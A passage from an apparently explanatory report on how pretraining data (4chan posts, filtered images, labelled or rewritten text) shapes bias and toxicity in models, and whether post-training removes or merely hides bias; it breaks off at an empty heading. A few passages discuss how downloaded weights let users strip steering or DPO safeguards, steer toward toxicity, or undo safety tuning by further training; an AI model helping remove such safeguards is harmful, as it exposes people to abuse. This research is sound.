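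The advantage of toxic data was clearer with gentler steering. With weak steering, the model trained on 4chan scored 16.25 and 20.09, at a loss of 2.65. The C4 model needed medium steering to reach 28.31 and 20.41, at a higher loss of 2.72. The DPO results are better evidence still, because DPO reduced the 4chan model's score on RealToxicityPrompts to about the level of the strongly steered C4 model with much less damage.

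These comparisons also indirectly test the idea of entanglement. If toxic data gives toxicity a more separate direction, removing a point of toxicity should raise the loss by less. This held with medium steering, where each point removed on ToxiGen raised the loss by about 0.006 in the model trained on 4chan and 0.009 in the C4 model. With strong steering, the increase was about 0.013 in both models, so the advantage seems to disappear.

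### Was it the toxicity that helped?

The models trained on 4chan also trained on more text overall, up to 28% more in the largest mixture. Keeping the amount of C4 constant ruled out the loss of clean text as an explanation for any harm, but it leaves open whether some of the benefit came from the extra text. The comparison with equal numbers of tokens covers MMLU but not toxicity after correction.

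Besides being more toxic than C4, 4chan posts are short, informal and conversational, while much of C4 is articles and product pages. A useful control would train models on C4 plus the same number of posts from a well-moderated forum. If those models were as easy to correct as the ones trained with 4chan posts, toxicity would not be the explanation.

The experiment also added far more toxic text than an ordinary web crawl contains. Meta estimated that about 0.2% of the English documents in Llama 2's training data were likely to be toxic, whereas the smallest addition in this experiment was 5%. The results therefore concern deliberately adding toxic text, and provide only indirect support for leaving in the small amount found in a crawl.

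Li and colleagues' findings also differ from Meta's claim that a model trained on toxic text needs fewer examples to learn safe behaviour. Li and colleagues gave their models the same post-training and compared the results. Testing Meta's claim would require varying the number of post-training examples to see how many each model needed.

### Lower toxicity is not equal treatment

RealToxicityPrompts and ToxiGen both test for toxic output, so the experiment cannot show whether the corrected models were less biased. ToxiGen comes closer to measuring bias because its prompts concern particular groups, but the paper reports only one average for all 13 groups. A steered model might also lower its Perspective score by avoiding harmless mentions of minorities, which would barely change its loss on general web text.

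Adding posts from 4chan's "Politically Incorrect" board also doesn't improve coverage of minorities, because the posts are no substitute for what minorities write about themselves. A model could learn hostile stereotypes from the posts, and steering might remove the insults but not the stereotypes.

Li and colleagues suggest that other researchers test whether their result holds for other features that developers filter for. Bias would be harder to test than toxicity because it may not have a single direction. Unequal treatment in hiring, for instance, might depend on many separate associations between names, schools and jobs.

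### Would it work in a larger model?

No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the experiment with models of the same size or larger, but other research has tested parts of the explanation.

*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) links how often a concept appears in the training data to how well the model represents it. Merullo, Smith and colleagues studied 25 kinds of fact, such as which city is a country's capital. They counted how often the two halves of each fact, such as "France" and "Paris", appeared near each other in the training data, then tested whether a simple linear formula could reproduce the model's step from one to the other. The more often the halves had appeared together, the better the formula worked, with a correlation of 0.82.

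The formula became reliable once the pairs had appeared together about 1,000 times on average for a model with 7 billion parameters, 2,000 times for one with 6 billion and 4,000 times for one with 1 billion. Merullo and colleagues warn that three models are too few to establish that model size affects this number. If the pattern holds, larger models need fewer examples, so adding toxic text would be less useful for them.

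How much toxic text a developer would need to add depends on whether the number of toxic examples matters or their share of the data. The Olmo-1B model with 10% 4chan posts in its training data was trained on roughly 2 billion tokens of them. A 5.93-trillion-token collection like Olmo 3's would contain about 12 billion toxic tokens if only 0.2% were toxic. If the number matters, an ordinary web crawl already supplies enough, and even a fairly strict filter might leave plenty. If the share matters, a developer would have to add an enormous amount of toxic text to get the same effect. Facts about capitals may also be a poor guide to toxicity, which is a much vaguer concept.

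A concept should also be easier to steer when the model represents it more clearly, and *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) supports this. Across 24 families of concepts, steering worked more strongly when a linear method could read the concept from the model more easily, with correlations between 0.86 and 0.91 in five models. Measurements on a model with 1.5 billion parameters also predicted the results for one with 8 billion, so developers may be able to use small models to judge which concepts they can steer in larger ones.

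Steering still works inconsistently. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) tested 150 concepts on three small models and found that the range of effective steering strengths differs substantially between concepts. A strength that suppresses insults might therefore be too weak for veiled contempt, or strong enough to garble the text. *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (2025) found that concepts become steerable at different points in training, and that steering towards some, such as anger, occasionally produced offensive output.

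### Related experiments with other kinds of bad data

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes experiments with larger models, with 6.9 billion parameters, and presents its findings as consistent with those of Li and colleagues, although it studies text about how AI systems behave rather than toxic language. The researchers added invented documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes decision and acts well. This reduced how often the base model chose the harmful option in test scenarios from 45% to 9%. Filtering out discussions of AI misbehaviour produced a smaller improvement.

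Many of these documents show the AI considering a harmful action and rejecting it, so the models did learn about bad behaviour. But when the researchers added documents in which AIs behave badly, the models became worse. 4chan posts are more like the second kind, because they rarely come with a correction. The experiment therefore supports showing a model bad behaviour in a context that rejects it, but gives little support for adding raw abuse.

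*Deep Ignorance* suggests that exposure to bad data helps only with tendencies that need no precise knowledge, such as writing insults. Detailed scientific facts come from a small number of documents, so a filter can keep them out. This would explain why filtering works more durably on dangerous knowledge than on toxic behaviour, and would reconcile the results, but the paper offers it as speculation.

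### Training a model against toxic text

A rival approach tries to stop the model from learning to produce toxic text. In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) began by estimating how much each training document contributed to a small model's toxic output. They removed the most influential documents and retrained the model. Removing up to 10% of the documents reduced toxicity by no more than 10%. Removing half reduced it by a third but made perplexity 21% worse.

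They then kept the documents and changed the training objective. Their method scores individual tokens instead of whole documents and selects at most 2% of tokens as promoting toxicity. The new objective penalizes the model for giving those tokens a high probability and trains it to predict the rest as usual.

In models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, this made output up to ten times less toxic than ordinary training did, and up to three times less toxic than standard corrections such as DPO. Coalson and colleagues report that the models remained fluent and had no internal direction for toxicity. That seems to contradict Li and colleagues, who wanted the direction to be as clear as possible so they could steer against it.

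The two papers agree that simply removing toxic documents is a weak method, and both use toxic text in training, but they differ on what the model should learn from it. A model without a concept of toxicity may be fine as a chatbot that only has to be polite, but the gap could be a handicap in content moderation. Nobody appears to have compared the two approaches on the same models. The penalty relies on an automatic classifier to choose its examples of toxic text, so it could teach a model to avoid harmless mentions of minorities.

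### Designing the stages together

Li and colleagues conclude more broadly from their results that developers should choose pretraining data for its effect on the finished system, after all the planned corrections, because the data that produces the best base model may not produce the best product. On this view, developers have to test whether filtering toxic text helps, and the answer may change when they switch from supervised fine-tuning to DPO.

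This argument is stronger than the case for adding 4chan posts because it doesn't depend on which data works better. Researchers who favour cleaner data have reached a similar position. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) argues that safety training only after pretraining may remain shallow, and that making the pretraining data safe is not enough. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) treats timing as another choice and finds benefits from introducing safety data at the start of pretraining or a fifth of the way through.

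Compute is the obstacle to choosing a mixture properly, because a developer would have to pretrain several models and put each through full post-training. Li and colleagues could do this because each of their models took less than 12 hours on 16 chips, whereas the larger Olmo 3 base model took weeks on a far bigger cluster.

Changing the data only near the end of base model training might take less compute. In *Alignment Pretraining*, post-trained models chose the harmful option in 13.2% of scenarios when the good examples were added throughout pretraining, and in 15.2% when they were added only in the last 1% of base model training. If toxic text worked the same way, a developer could train one base model almost to the end, then finish several copies with different mixtures and correct each one. Nobody seems to have tried this with toxic text.

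### When users can remove the correction

The case for toxic data depends on the correction staying in place. Steering happens while the model runs, so anyone who downloads the weights can leave it out. They would have the uncorrected model, which scored 46.08 for toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts, compared with 31.15 for the model trained on C4 alone. They could also steer the model toward toxicity, and a clearer representation of toxicity might make that easier too.

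DPO changes a model's weights, but further training can undo such changes, even by accident. In *Safety Pretraining*, a safety-tuned model complied with harmful requests nearly four times as often after ordinary training on mathematics problems, though the experiment did not measure toxicity.

Suppose, as a rough approximation, that removing DPO returns each model to its original toxicity. On RealToxicityPrompts, the model trained on 4chan would still produce less toxic text on average than the C4 model unless people removed DPO in more than 53% of uses. On ToxiGen, the figure is 58%. But people who remove DPO on purpose are more likely to want abusive text and to post it where it hurts someone, so removal in a much smaller share of uses could outweigh the benefit.

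Filtering is not a complete solution for downloadable models either. *Deep Ignorance* reports that, in tests, filtering harmful text out of the training data did not consistently make a model's safeguards harder to remove. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) still describes filtering as the safer option while post-training safeguards remain weak, but it is about dangerous knowledge. The advantage of filtering out toxic text is that the model produces less abuse when nobody has corrected it.

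A provider that runs the model on its own servers can keep the correction on for every customer, so it has more to gain from training on toxic data than a provider that releases the weights. It would still have to test the corrected model for unequal treatment.

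## Can data be rebalanced, labelled or rewritten instead of removed?

Filtering out toxic text reduces coverage, while keeping it means developers must rely on later correction. Before pretraining, developers can also change how much each item counts (reweighting), attach a label or comment to harmful items (labelling), or have a language model rewrite them. The best evidence on reweighting comes from models that handle images, while researchers have tested labelling and rewriting mainly on text.

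### How a filter removed women from DALL·E 2's training data

DALL·E 2, an early program for generating pictures from written descriptions, was trained on hundreds of millions of captioned images from the internet. In June 2022, OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* described how the company removed violent and sexual images before training and then had to correct a side effect of removing them.

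The team trained image classifiers to find the unwanted pictures and set them to catch nearly all of them, even though this meant flagging many acceptable ones too. It chose this setting because it could always teach the model more later, but making it forget something would be hard. The filters removed about 5% of the images, and most of the removed images did not break OpenAI's content rules.

To check the effect, the team trained two copies of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, one on the full data and one on the filtered data. The model trained on filtered data produced less explicit material but also fewer images of women. For the prompt "a ceo", the model trained on the full data produced more images of men than women, and the other produced almost only images of men.

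Filtering cut the frequency of the word "woman" in the captions by 14% and of "man" by 6%. OpenAI suggested two causes for the disparity. The original images may have shown women in sexualised contexts more often than men, in which case even an accurate filter would remove more images of women. The classifiers may also have been biased. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card*, about the next version, gives much the same explanation.

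### Weighting the images that remain

To address this, OpenAI made some of the remaining images count for more during training. A weight multiplies an image's contribution to the model's error, so a weight of 2 has the same effect as showing the image twice.

Let u(x) be the share of images of kind x in the unfiltered collection, and f(x) their share in the filtered one. The weighted collection matches the original if w(x) × f(x) = u(x), so the right weight is

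w(x) = u(x) / f(x)

Nobody can list these shares for every kind of image, so OpenAI estimated the ratio with another classifier. It drew equal numbers of images from the two collections and trained the classifier to guess which collection each came from. By Bayes' rule, the probabilities are

P(unfiltered | x) = u(x) / [u(x) + f(x)]

P(filtered | x) = f(x) / [u(x) + f(x)]

Dividing the probability that an image came from the unfiltered collection by the probability that it came from the filtered one cancels their shared denominator and leaves the weight, u(x) / f(x). If the classifier gives an image an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered collection, the image's weight is 0.8 / 0.2, or 4.

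In an invented example, a collection has 1,000 images of women and 1,000 of men, and a filter removes 30% of the images of women and 10% of the images of men.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Images before filtering | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Images left | 700 | 900 |
| Share of what is left | 43.75% | 56.25% |
| Weight | 1/0.7, about 1.43 | 1/0.9, about 1.11 |
| Weighted total | 1,000 | 1,000 |

A classifier that could only distinguish images of women from images of men would give women a weight of 0.5/0.4375, or about 1.14, and men a weight of 0.5/0.5625, or about 0.89. Both are 0.8 times the weights in the table, because they are ratios of shares instead of counts and the filter kept 80% of the images. The balance between women and men is the same because both weights change by the same factor.

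OpenAI deliberately kept its classifier weak. A classifier that learned the filter's exact rule would recognise every removed image but could not tell the remaining ones apart, so it would weight them all equally. A weaker classifier picks up only broad changes, such as pictures of women becoming rarer.

After further training on the reweighted data, the filtered GLIDE model behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the examples that had gone wrong. The weighted frequencies of "man" and "woman" were within about 1% of their original values. Keyword counts are a rough measure, since they don't measure how the pictures show women.

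Reweighting cannot restore a kind of image that the filter removed entirely. If 50 of the 1,000 images of women showed breastfeeding and the filter removed all 50, the weighted total for women would still be 1,000, but none of those images would show breastfeeding. If only one such image survived, a large weight would make the model learn from the same picture repeatedly. OpenAI also aimed only to undo the filter's effect, so a perfectly reweighted model would still draw mostly men for "a ceo", as the unfiltered model did.

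### Balancing women and men

A developer can instead weight the data to make it more balanced than it was originally. *CLIP the Bias* (Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested this on CLIP, a type of model that learns to match images with captions. Such models can search for or sort pictures, and they often serve as the visual part of larger systems.

The Google DeepMind researchers measured two kinds of bias. Representation bias is a default guess about gender, such as matching a picture of a car with "man" rather than "woman". Association bias is a link between gender and something else, in this case occupation.

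Their algorithm gives each image-caption pair a weight *q* between 0 and 1, which determines how likely the pair is to stay in the data. In a simplified version for pictures of one person, let *s* be 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, let π be the desired share of women, and let *y* be 1 if the picture shows a given occupation and 0 otherwise. The weights then have to make two averages close to zero:

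average of *q*(*s* − π) ≈ 0

average of *q*(*s* − π)*y* ≈ 0

The upper condition balances women and men overall, and the lower one balances them within the occupation. If the data had 80 female and 20 male nurses and π were 0.5, weights of 0.25 for the women and 1 for the men would leave about 20 of each. The algorithm has to meet such conditions for many occupations at once. The researchers were able to do this while keeping about 90% of the pairs.

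They trained more than 150 models, most of them on a billion pairs each. Balancing reduced both biases, whereas training on a larger amount of unbalanced data did little to improve the default guess. They also tried to remove the links between gender and related objects, such as computers and briefcases. This improved the default guess further but made the occupation links worse, probably because the algorithm could not satisfy all the extra conditions at once.

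The default guess depended mostly on the data a model saw last, so balancing only the final 10% of training changed it substantially. Occupation links changed gradually, in proportion to the share of training that used balanced data. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues therefore recommend balancing from the start.

They also trained two models of a newer design, SigLIP, on 10 billion pairs that had passed a quality filter. To test association bias, they gave each model a picture of a man and one of a woman and asked which person had a certain job. The gap in the table is the difference between the model's chances of choosing the man and the woman, for the job where that difference was largest.

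| Test | Without balancing | With balancing |
|---|---|---|
| Gap on FairFace portraits | 38.8 points | 29.9 points |
| Gap on UTKFace portraits | 38.2 points | 33.7 points |
| Gap on MIAP everyday scenes | 28.4 points | 20.5 points |
| Objects recognised correctly (ImageNet) | 77.0% | 77.5% |
| Right caption among the top five (COCO) | 86.0% | 87.1% |

With a gap of 29.9 points, the balanced model still chose one gender about 65% of the time for that job. Balancing did not lower its scores on the two general tests. In the earlier models, however, balancing improved object recognition but made the models worse at matching captions to pictures, because it removed pairs that showed people, and people appear in over 40% of the COCO pictures.

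Alabdulmohsin and colleagues conclude that balancing data helps but is not enough to make a model behave fairly in use. Balancing also requires group labels for the whole collection. In their study, software inferred each person's gender from the picture and caption, so the method can only balance groups that the software recognises.

Google DeepMind later used the method in a released model. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) reports that the original SigLIP matched random images with "men" rather than "women" more than 85% of the time, about 35.5 points from an even split. The new model of the same size was 7.3 points from an even split. It also differed in many other ways, so balancing may not explain all of the drop. The accuracy gaps between rich and poor households, and between world regions, shrank very little or not at all.

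### Keeping data from more languages and places

The gaps between households and regions may depend more on which pages developers collect. Many developers of image-text models have kept only English captions. In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) compared this practice with training on captions in all languages, either in the original or machine-translated into English. They trained three models on each version of the data, with 10 billion image-caption pairs per model.

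| Test | English only | All languages | All languages, translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household objects worldwide (Dollar Street) | 48.5% | 48.8% | 50.0% |
| Landmarks worldwide (GLDv2) | 43.8% | 46.2% | 49.5% |
| Everyday objects by region (GeoDE) | 91.8% | 92.0% | 92.8% |
| Objects, mostly from Western countries (ImageNet) | 70.4% | 66.8% | 68.2% |

A model trained only on English data misidentified the Milad Tower in Tehran as the CN Tower in Toronto. Its accuracy in identifying household belongings was 29.9% for the lowest-income households and 62.4% for the highest-income ones, a gap of 32.5 points. Training on translated global data reduced the gap to 27.4 points, which is still large.

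The filter that caused this removed captions because they weren't in English, not because they were offensive. Standard tests didn't reveal the damage because models trained only on English captions score better on ImageNet. A developer who relied on that test would conclude that removing non-English captions had improved the model.

Pouget and colleagues suggest pretraining on global data and then training briefly on English pairs. When English made up the last sixth of training, the model matched the English-only score on ImageNet, but its landmark score fell to 45.9%, losing most of the benefit of global data. Mixing the two kinds of data equally throughout was a better compromise, with scores of 48.3% on landmarks and 69.7% on ImageNet. But a developer with a finished model would have to start again, using more than 12 times as much compute as a short final stage.

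These tests measure how well a model recognises things from different places. Pouget and colleagues distinguish this from fairness and stereotypes, which they did not study. The title "No Filter" refers to filtering by language, since even their global data left out sensitive material and personal information.

*Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that more data can broaden a model's coverage of the world without reducing its stereotypes. A model trained on 100 billion different image-text pairs identified the country a household picture came from more accurately than one trained ten times on the same 10 billion pairs (41.7% against 35.9%). But whether the data contained 1, 10 or 100 billion pairs, the models labelled random images "Male" rather than "Female" about 85% of the time. Links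 between gender and occupation also did not weaken with more data.

In the same study, a quality filter that kept the pairs whose captions best matched their pictures improved scores on Western tests but lowered them on tests of cultural diversity. Raising the share of each of seven rare languages to 1% clearly improved results in those languages and slightly worsened results in common ones. Maori made up only about 0.001% of the original data, or roughly a million pairs out of 100 billion. Each pair would have to appear about 1,000 times for Maori to reach 1% of a training run of 100 billion pairs. This repetition would reinforce what the pairs contain, but it couldn't add material that Maori speakers never put online.

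### Labelling toxic text

Labelling toxic text lets a model learn from it while marking it as something to avoid. Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023), in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, scored pieces of training text with Perspective and tried two kinds of label: a number, such as "toxicity: 0.1", and a sentence, such as "This is a non-toxic post". They labelled most of the toxic pieces and many of the least toxic ones, but left about two thirds of the data unlabelled so that the models would also learn from ordinary text.

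For comparison, the researchers trained models on filtered data, in which harmless text replaced the toxic 4%. The models had 357 million or 1.3 billion parameters. To get clean output from a model trained with labels, they put the non-toxic label before each prompt. With sentence labels, the chance that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic fell by 61%, compared with 17% for filtering. In a model with 8.3 billion parameters, the reductions were 70% and 20%.

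Most of the benefit came from using the label in the prompt. Without the label in the prompt, the reduction from sentence labels was 54 percentage points smaller, which would make sentence labelling less effective than the filter. The researchers did not report giving the same instruction to a model trained without labels. Li and colleagues found that a plain instruction could reduce toxicity in Olmo-1B, so some of the 61% reduction might have come from the instruction alone.

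Labelling had no clear advantage over filtering for recognising offensive text. Compared with ordinary training, the smaller models improved by 1.3% with sentence labels and by 2.5% with filtering. In a separate test, removing toxic documents without replacing them made recognition 8% worse. Much of the harm that researchers attribute to filtering may therefore come from training on less text.

Prabhumoye and colleagues acknowledge that Perspective is biased against marginalised groups. Labelling keeps a harmless post in African American English in the training data, but may mark it as toxic. The model could then learn to avoid the dialect when asked for polite text. Anyone who can write the prompt can also use the label to request toxic output.

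*Safety Pretraining* uses a similar idea without asking the user to write a label. Its developers scattered a marker through unsafe passages. While the finished model writes, a program checks how likely each possible continuation is to lead to the marker and discards the riskier half. Combined with rewritten text and other added material, this method reduced compliance with harmful requests to about 8%, measured after ordinary training on mathematics problems. When the developers added the marker only after pretraining, compliance was about 30%. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* found this kind of steering safest when the safety data was present from the beginning.

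A newer method replaces the label with a short reflection on the document. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write these reflections, based on a written list of values. They added reflections to every document that a classifier rated harmful and to an equal amount of harmless text, so that the model being trained would not expect them only on harmful material. The reflections averaged 53 tokens and lengthened the training data by about 0.55%.

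Models with 3 billion parameters trained this way were better at resisting attempts to bypass their safety training than a model trained without the harmful documents. Adding comments from the start also led to better choices in moral dilemmas, while adding them only near the end did not. The advantage of starting early grew from about 4 percentage points in a smaller model to 19 in the larger one.

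Unlike a toxicity score, a comment can explain what is wrong with a passage. But the model that wrote the comments was given only the text before each one. If an article quotes a racist speech and condemns it two paragraphs later, a comment placed in between might attribute the speech's views to the article's writer. Minder and colleagues did not test how their models portray or treat social groups, so whether comments reduce bias is unknown.

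### Rewriting harmful text

Rewriting is meant to keep the information in a harmful page while changing its presentation. *Safety Pretraining* used Llama 3.1 to turn unsafe pages into lessons, podcasts and conversations, producing over 100 billion tokens. A model trained on the safest web text plus rewritten pages complied with 33.6% of harmful requests, compared with 38.8% for a model trained on the raw data. Conversations in which an assistant refuses harmful requests lowered the rate to 25.1%, and articles explaining why such requests are wrong lowered it to 20.0%.

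Rewriting can lose information, as one of the paper's examples shows. The original page describes a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, with two Black victims hanging and a third on the ground, and notes that such postcards were popular souvenirs. In the rewritten version, a child asks a parent about a picture of people hanging from trees, and the parent explains that lynchings were a painful part of history and often connected to racism.

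Unlike the caption, the new text condemns what happened. But its opening omits the city, year and number of victims, and adds trees that the original never mentions. The model seems to have replaced a particular crime with a generic account of a lynching. Across billions of words, substitutions like this could make the data more uniform, even if every page is written more considerately.

Rewriting is especially risky for testimony. A polite version of a man's account of racist abuse might preserve the event but lose his anger, his dialect and the slur itself. The topic would still be in the data, but in a language model's wording instead of his. Trhlik and colleagues suspected that polite rewriting reduced bias so little in their small model partly because it added the rewriting model's own habits to the data.

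Machine translation is also a form of rewriting. Pouget and colleagues found that it improved their models' results on tests with English labels, but they warn that it can lose cultural context.

Some tools target bias instead of toxicity. *UnBias-Plus* (2026) describes a system that marks biased phrases, explains the problem and suggests neutral replacements. Its developers tested several versions on 175 biased and 175 unbiased samples, with another language model as the main judge. The versions that were better at detecting bias and leaving unbiased text alone were less precise in editing individual phrases. A tool like this might catch a politely worded stereotype but, like a filter, would find nothing to correct in ordinary sentences about male engineers. Balancing the data or adding gender-swapped copies is better suited to a dataset in which most engineers are male.

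A developer who mainly wants to lose less text can also remove only the harmful words. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* tested this by trying to keep medical knowledge out of models. Filtering individual tokens suppressed the knowledge as effectively as filtering whole documents, with less damage to other abilities. However, removing a slur from a memoir might also remove the point of the sentence.

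### Comparing the options

| Option | Main cost | Group labels needed? | What stays uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights that undo a filter | Training one extra classifier | No | Bias in the original data, and whatever the filter removed completely |
| Balancing groups | Labelling the collection and dropping some of it | Yes | Groups and associations that nobody listed |
| Broader mix of languages | Slightly lower scores on Western tests | No, only the language | Stereotypes |
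| Labels or comments | Scoring the whole collection, and writing any comments | No | The scorer's mistakes, and toxic text that users can still bring out |
| Rewriting | Running a language model over every harmful page | No | Polite stereotypes, plus any the rewriting model adds |

Only one of these options directly targets unequal associations between groups, and it needs the most sensitive information, such as a person's ethnicity or religion. Guessing these from a web page is less reliable than guessing gender from a photograph, and the law limits how developers may use such labels.

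Balancing also gets harder as the list of groups grows. With 2 genders and 50 occupations, the algorithm in "CLIP the Bias" has to meet 102 conditions, one for each gender and one for each pairing of a gender with an occupation. With 10 ethnic groups instead of 2 genders, it would have to meet 510. To stop a model from ranking accountants by their names, a developer might have to add schools, neighbourhoods and first languages to the list. In the image experiments, extra conditions of this kind weakened the correction for occupations.

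## Does training after pretraining remove bias or hide it?

Reweighting, labelling and rewriting all require costly pretraining on the changed data, so developers rely heavily on post-training to correct bias. Post-training clearly changes how models talk about social groups, but many of the associations behind stereotypes seem to remain. In recent tests, models rated job candidates with Black or Arab names slightly higher than identical candidates with White names, but the same models rated people much lower if they wrote in African American English.

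### How post-training changes behaviour

Suppose a base model gives accountants with names common in one ethnic group lower scores than others with the same qualifications. The developer could use supervised fine-tuning to train the model on pairs of applications that differ only in the name and are given the same score. The developer could also ask people to compare pairs of the model's answers, then train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer people would choose. The main model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Or the developer could write principles, such as a rule to judge applicants only on their qualifications, and have a language model criticise, rewrite or rate answers according to them.

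All these methods adjust the weights until the model gives better answers to a chosen set of prompts, but they don't control how it arrives at those answers. The model might lose the association between the names and poor work, which would remove the bias. Or it might keep the association and learn to ignore names whenever a prompt looks like a hiring decision. That would only suppress the bias, which could return if an employer worded the request differently or if an applicant's school suggested the same background as their name.

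Researchers can't tell from equal scores on the training prompts whether training removed a bias or suppressed it. To find out, they have to change the cue or the situation, or examine the model's activations. Trhlik and colleagues warn that corrections to finished models often mask only the bias that simple tests can detect. For instance, after a method deletes the gender information that a linear probe can read, a more complex probe can often still find some.

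Post-training can also add bias. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research in which reward models were about 4% less accurate on text in African American English and often scored it lower. A model trained on such scores would learn to avoid the dialect.

### Does bias in a base model reach later tasks?

In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) tested the "bias transfer hypothesis", the idea that stereotypes from pretraining cause harm in whatever task a model later performs. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, an early language model similar to BERT, on labelled examples of two tasks.

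One task was to identify people's occupations from more than 400,000 online biographies with the pronouns removed. The resulting classifier recognised surgeons 1.3 times as often when the original biography used "he" as when it used "she". The researchers then altered the base model before fine-tuning by adding random noise to its weights, skipping pretraining, or subtracting gender information from its representations of words. None of these changes made much difference to the bias. Even when they applied the subtraction method at 50 times its normal strength, the pattern of bias across occupations after fine-tuning was almost the same as without it, with a correlation of 0.96.

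The fine-tuning data explained far more than the base model's bias did. A 10% increase in the share of an occupation's biographies that used "she" was associated with a 6.5% increase in how often the classifier recognised women in that occupation, relative to men. A large change in the base model's bias, about as big as the one the subtraction method achieved for nurses, was associated with a change of only 0.5%.

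Pretraining mattered more in the other task, which was to detect toxic comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages. Steed and colleagues removed every comment that mentioned one of 50 identity terms, such as "gay", from the fine-tuning data. The classifier built on RoBERTa still wrongly flagged comments about much the same groups (a correlation of 0.93 with the original pattern), and it labelled the single word "gay" as toxic. When they repeated the test with a model that had not been pretrained, the original pattern disappeared (a correlation of 0.09). They suspect that RoBERTa had learned from web text that people often use such words as insults.

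Bias from pretraining had its clearest effect where the fine-tuning data contained nothing about a group. If an employer trains a classifier on hundreds of thousands of past applications, those applications may influence the results more than the base model does. But most users of a general-purpose model supply only an instruction and perhaps a few examples, so the results depend far more on pretraining.

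Reductions in bias can also last through later training. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) describes a fine-tuning stage designed to reduce bias. The reduction could carry over when the researchers fine-tuned the model again for another task, without further correction.

In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) at Apple studied larger models of the kind behind chatbots. They used sentences that mention two occupations and a pronoun, such as "The mechanic called the nurse because she was late". The model has to identify which person the pronoun refers to. For each of 40 occupations, the researchers measured the size of the difference between how often the model chose it when the pronoun was "he" and when it was "she", then averaged these differences. They compared base models with versions of them after instruction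 tuning, a form of supervised fine-tuning.

| Model | Average gap, base model | Average gap after instruction tuning | Correlation across occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 40.9 points | 34.1 points | 0.99 |
| Falcon 40B | 30.9 points | 29.5 points | 0.98 |

Sivakumar and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning does not substantially change a model's biases. The small reductions support this conclusion, at least for these two models. The correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because they show only that the same occupations lean the same way, and by similar amounts relative to each other. The correlation would be 1 even if training halved every gap.

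Something close to this happened with Llama 3 70B, the largest model in the study. When the researchers posed the problem as a multiple-choice question instead of comparing the probabilities the model assigned to possible continuations, its average gap fell from 22.0 to 9.9 points, but the correlation was still 0.94. Nearly all the remaining bias was in sentences where the pronoun could refer to either person. In sentences with only one correct reading, the gap was 2.7 points. A hiring model might likewise treat clearly qualified applicants alike but rely on stereotypes when two candidates are close.

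### When do biases form?

Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, measured bias in more than 780 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. They used the same two stereotype tests as Trhlik and colleagues, StereoSet and a revised version of CrowS-Pairs. In a one-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, most of the preference for stereotypes appeared in the first 7% of pretraining, as the model was learning basic language skills. The preference then stayed roughly level through the rest of pretraining and every stage of post-training.

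The more often a stereotyped pairing of words appeared in the training data relative to its opposite, the more strongly the model tended to prefer the stereotyped sentence. This relationship appeared after about 2,000 training steps and remained after post-training.

The researchers also looked for the parts of the model responsible for its stereotypes. In a sentence that calls the people of Italy lazy, for example, they scrambled the model's representation of "Italy", which disrupted its preference for the stereotype. They then restored the original activations a little at a time to find which ones brought the preference back. Post-trained models relied on largely the same parts as the base models they came from. This is fairly direct evidence that post-training leaves the parts responsible for a stereotype in place, though only for models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters.

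However, neither test measures how a model treats people. A post-trained model could stop acting on a stereotype and still identify the stereotyped sentence as common on the web.

Yahia and colleagues conclude that developers need to reduce bias during pretraining, but their results don't show that this would be easy. Overall scores changed little across models trained on 25 different selections of data. Across five mixtures of two large collections, models preferred the stereotype in 61.0% to 63.5% of StereoSet examples. A filter that kept only the top tenth of documents by quality raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.7 points in one collection and lowered it by 1.9 in another. None of these selections was meant to reduce bias, so a targeted change such as adding gender-swapped sentences might do better.

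### Swapping the post-training data

If post-training determined a model's biases, two base models with the same post-training should end up with similar biases. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested this with OLMo-7B and T5-11B. They trained each base model on the instruction data its developers had used and on the other model's, three times per combination, and measured 32 biases. Most were errors of reasoning, such as preferring a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with 10% mortality, but they also included stereotyping and favouritism towards one's own group.

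Models that shared pretraining had more similar biases than models that shared instruction data. On a standard score of how well items fit their groups, which runs from −1 to 1, grouping the models by pretraining scored 0.10 and grouping them by instruction data scored 0.03. The researchers found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned.

Both scores are low, so neither explanation accounts for most of the variation. The researchers also saved computing time by training only a small set of added weights, and they cut one instruction dataset from 15 million examples to 350,000. Full training might have had a larger effect.

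Their results also show that post-training can bring out a bias that was barely visible before, rather than removing or hiding it. On a test of whether a conclusion's believability affects how a model judges an argument, both base models scored close to zero. After their original instruction tuning, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. When the researchers swapped the instruction data, most versions of each model stayed biased in the same direction, so something in the base model must have influenced that direction.

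### Dialect prejudice

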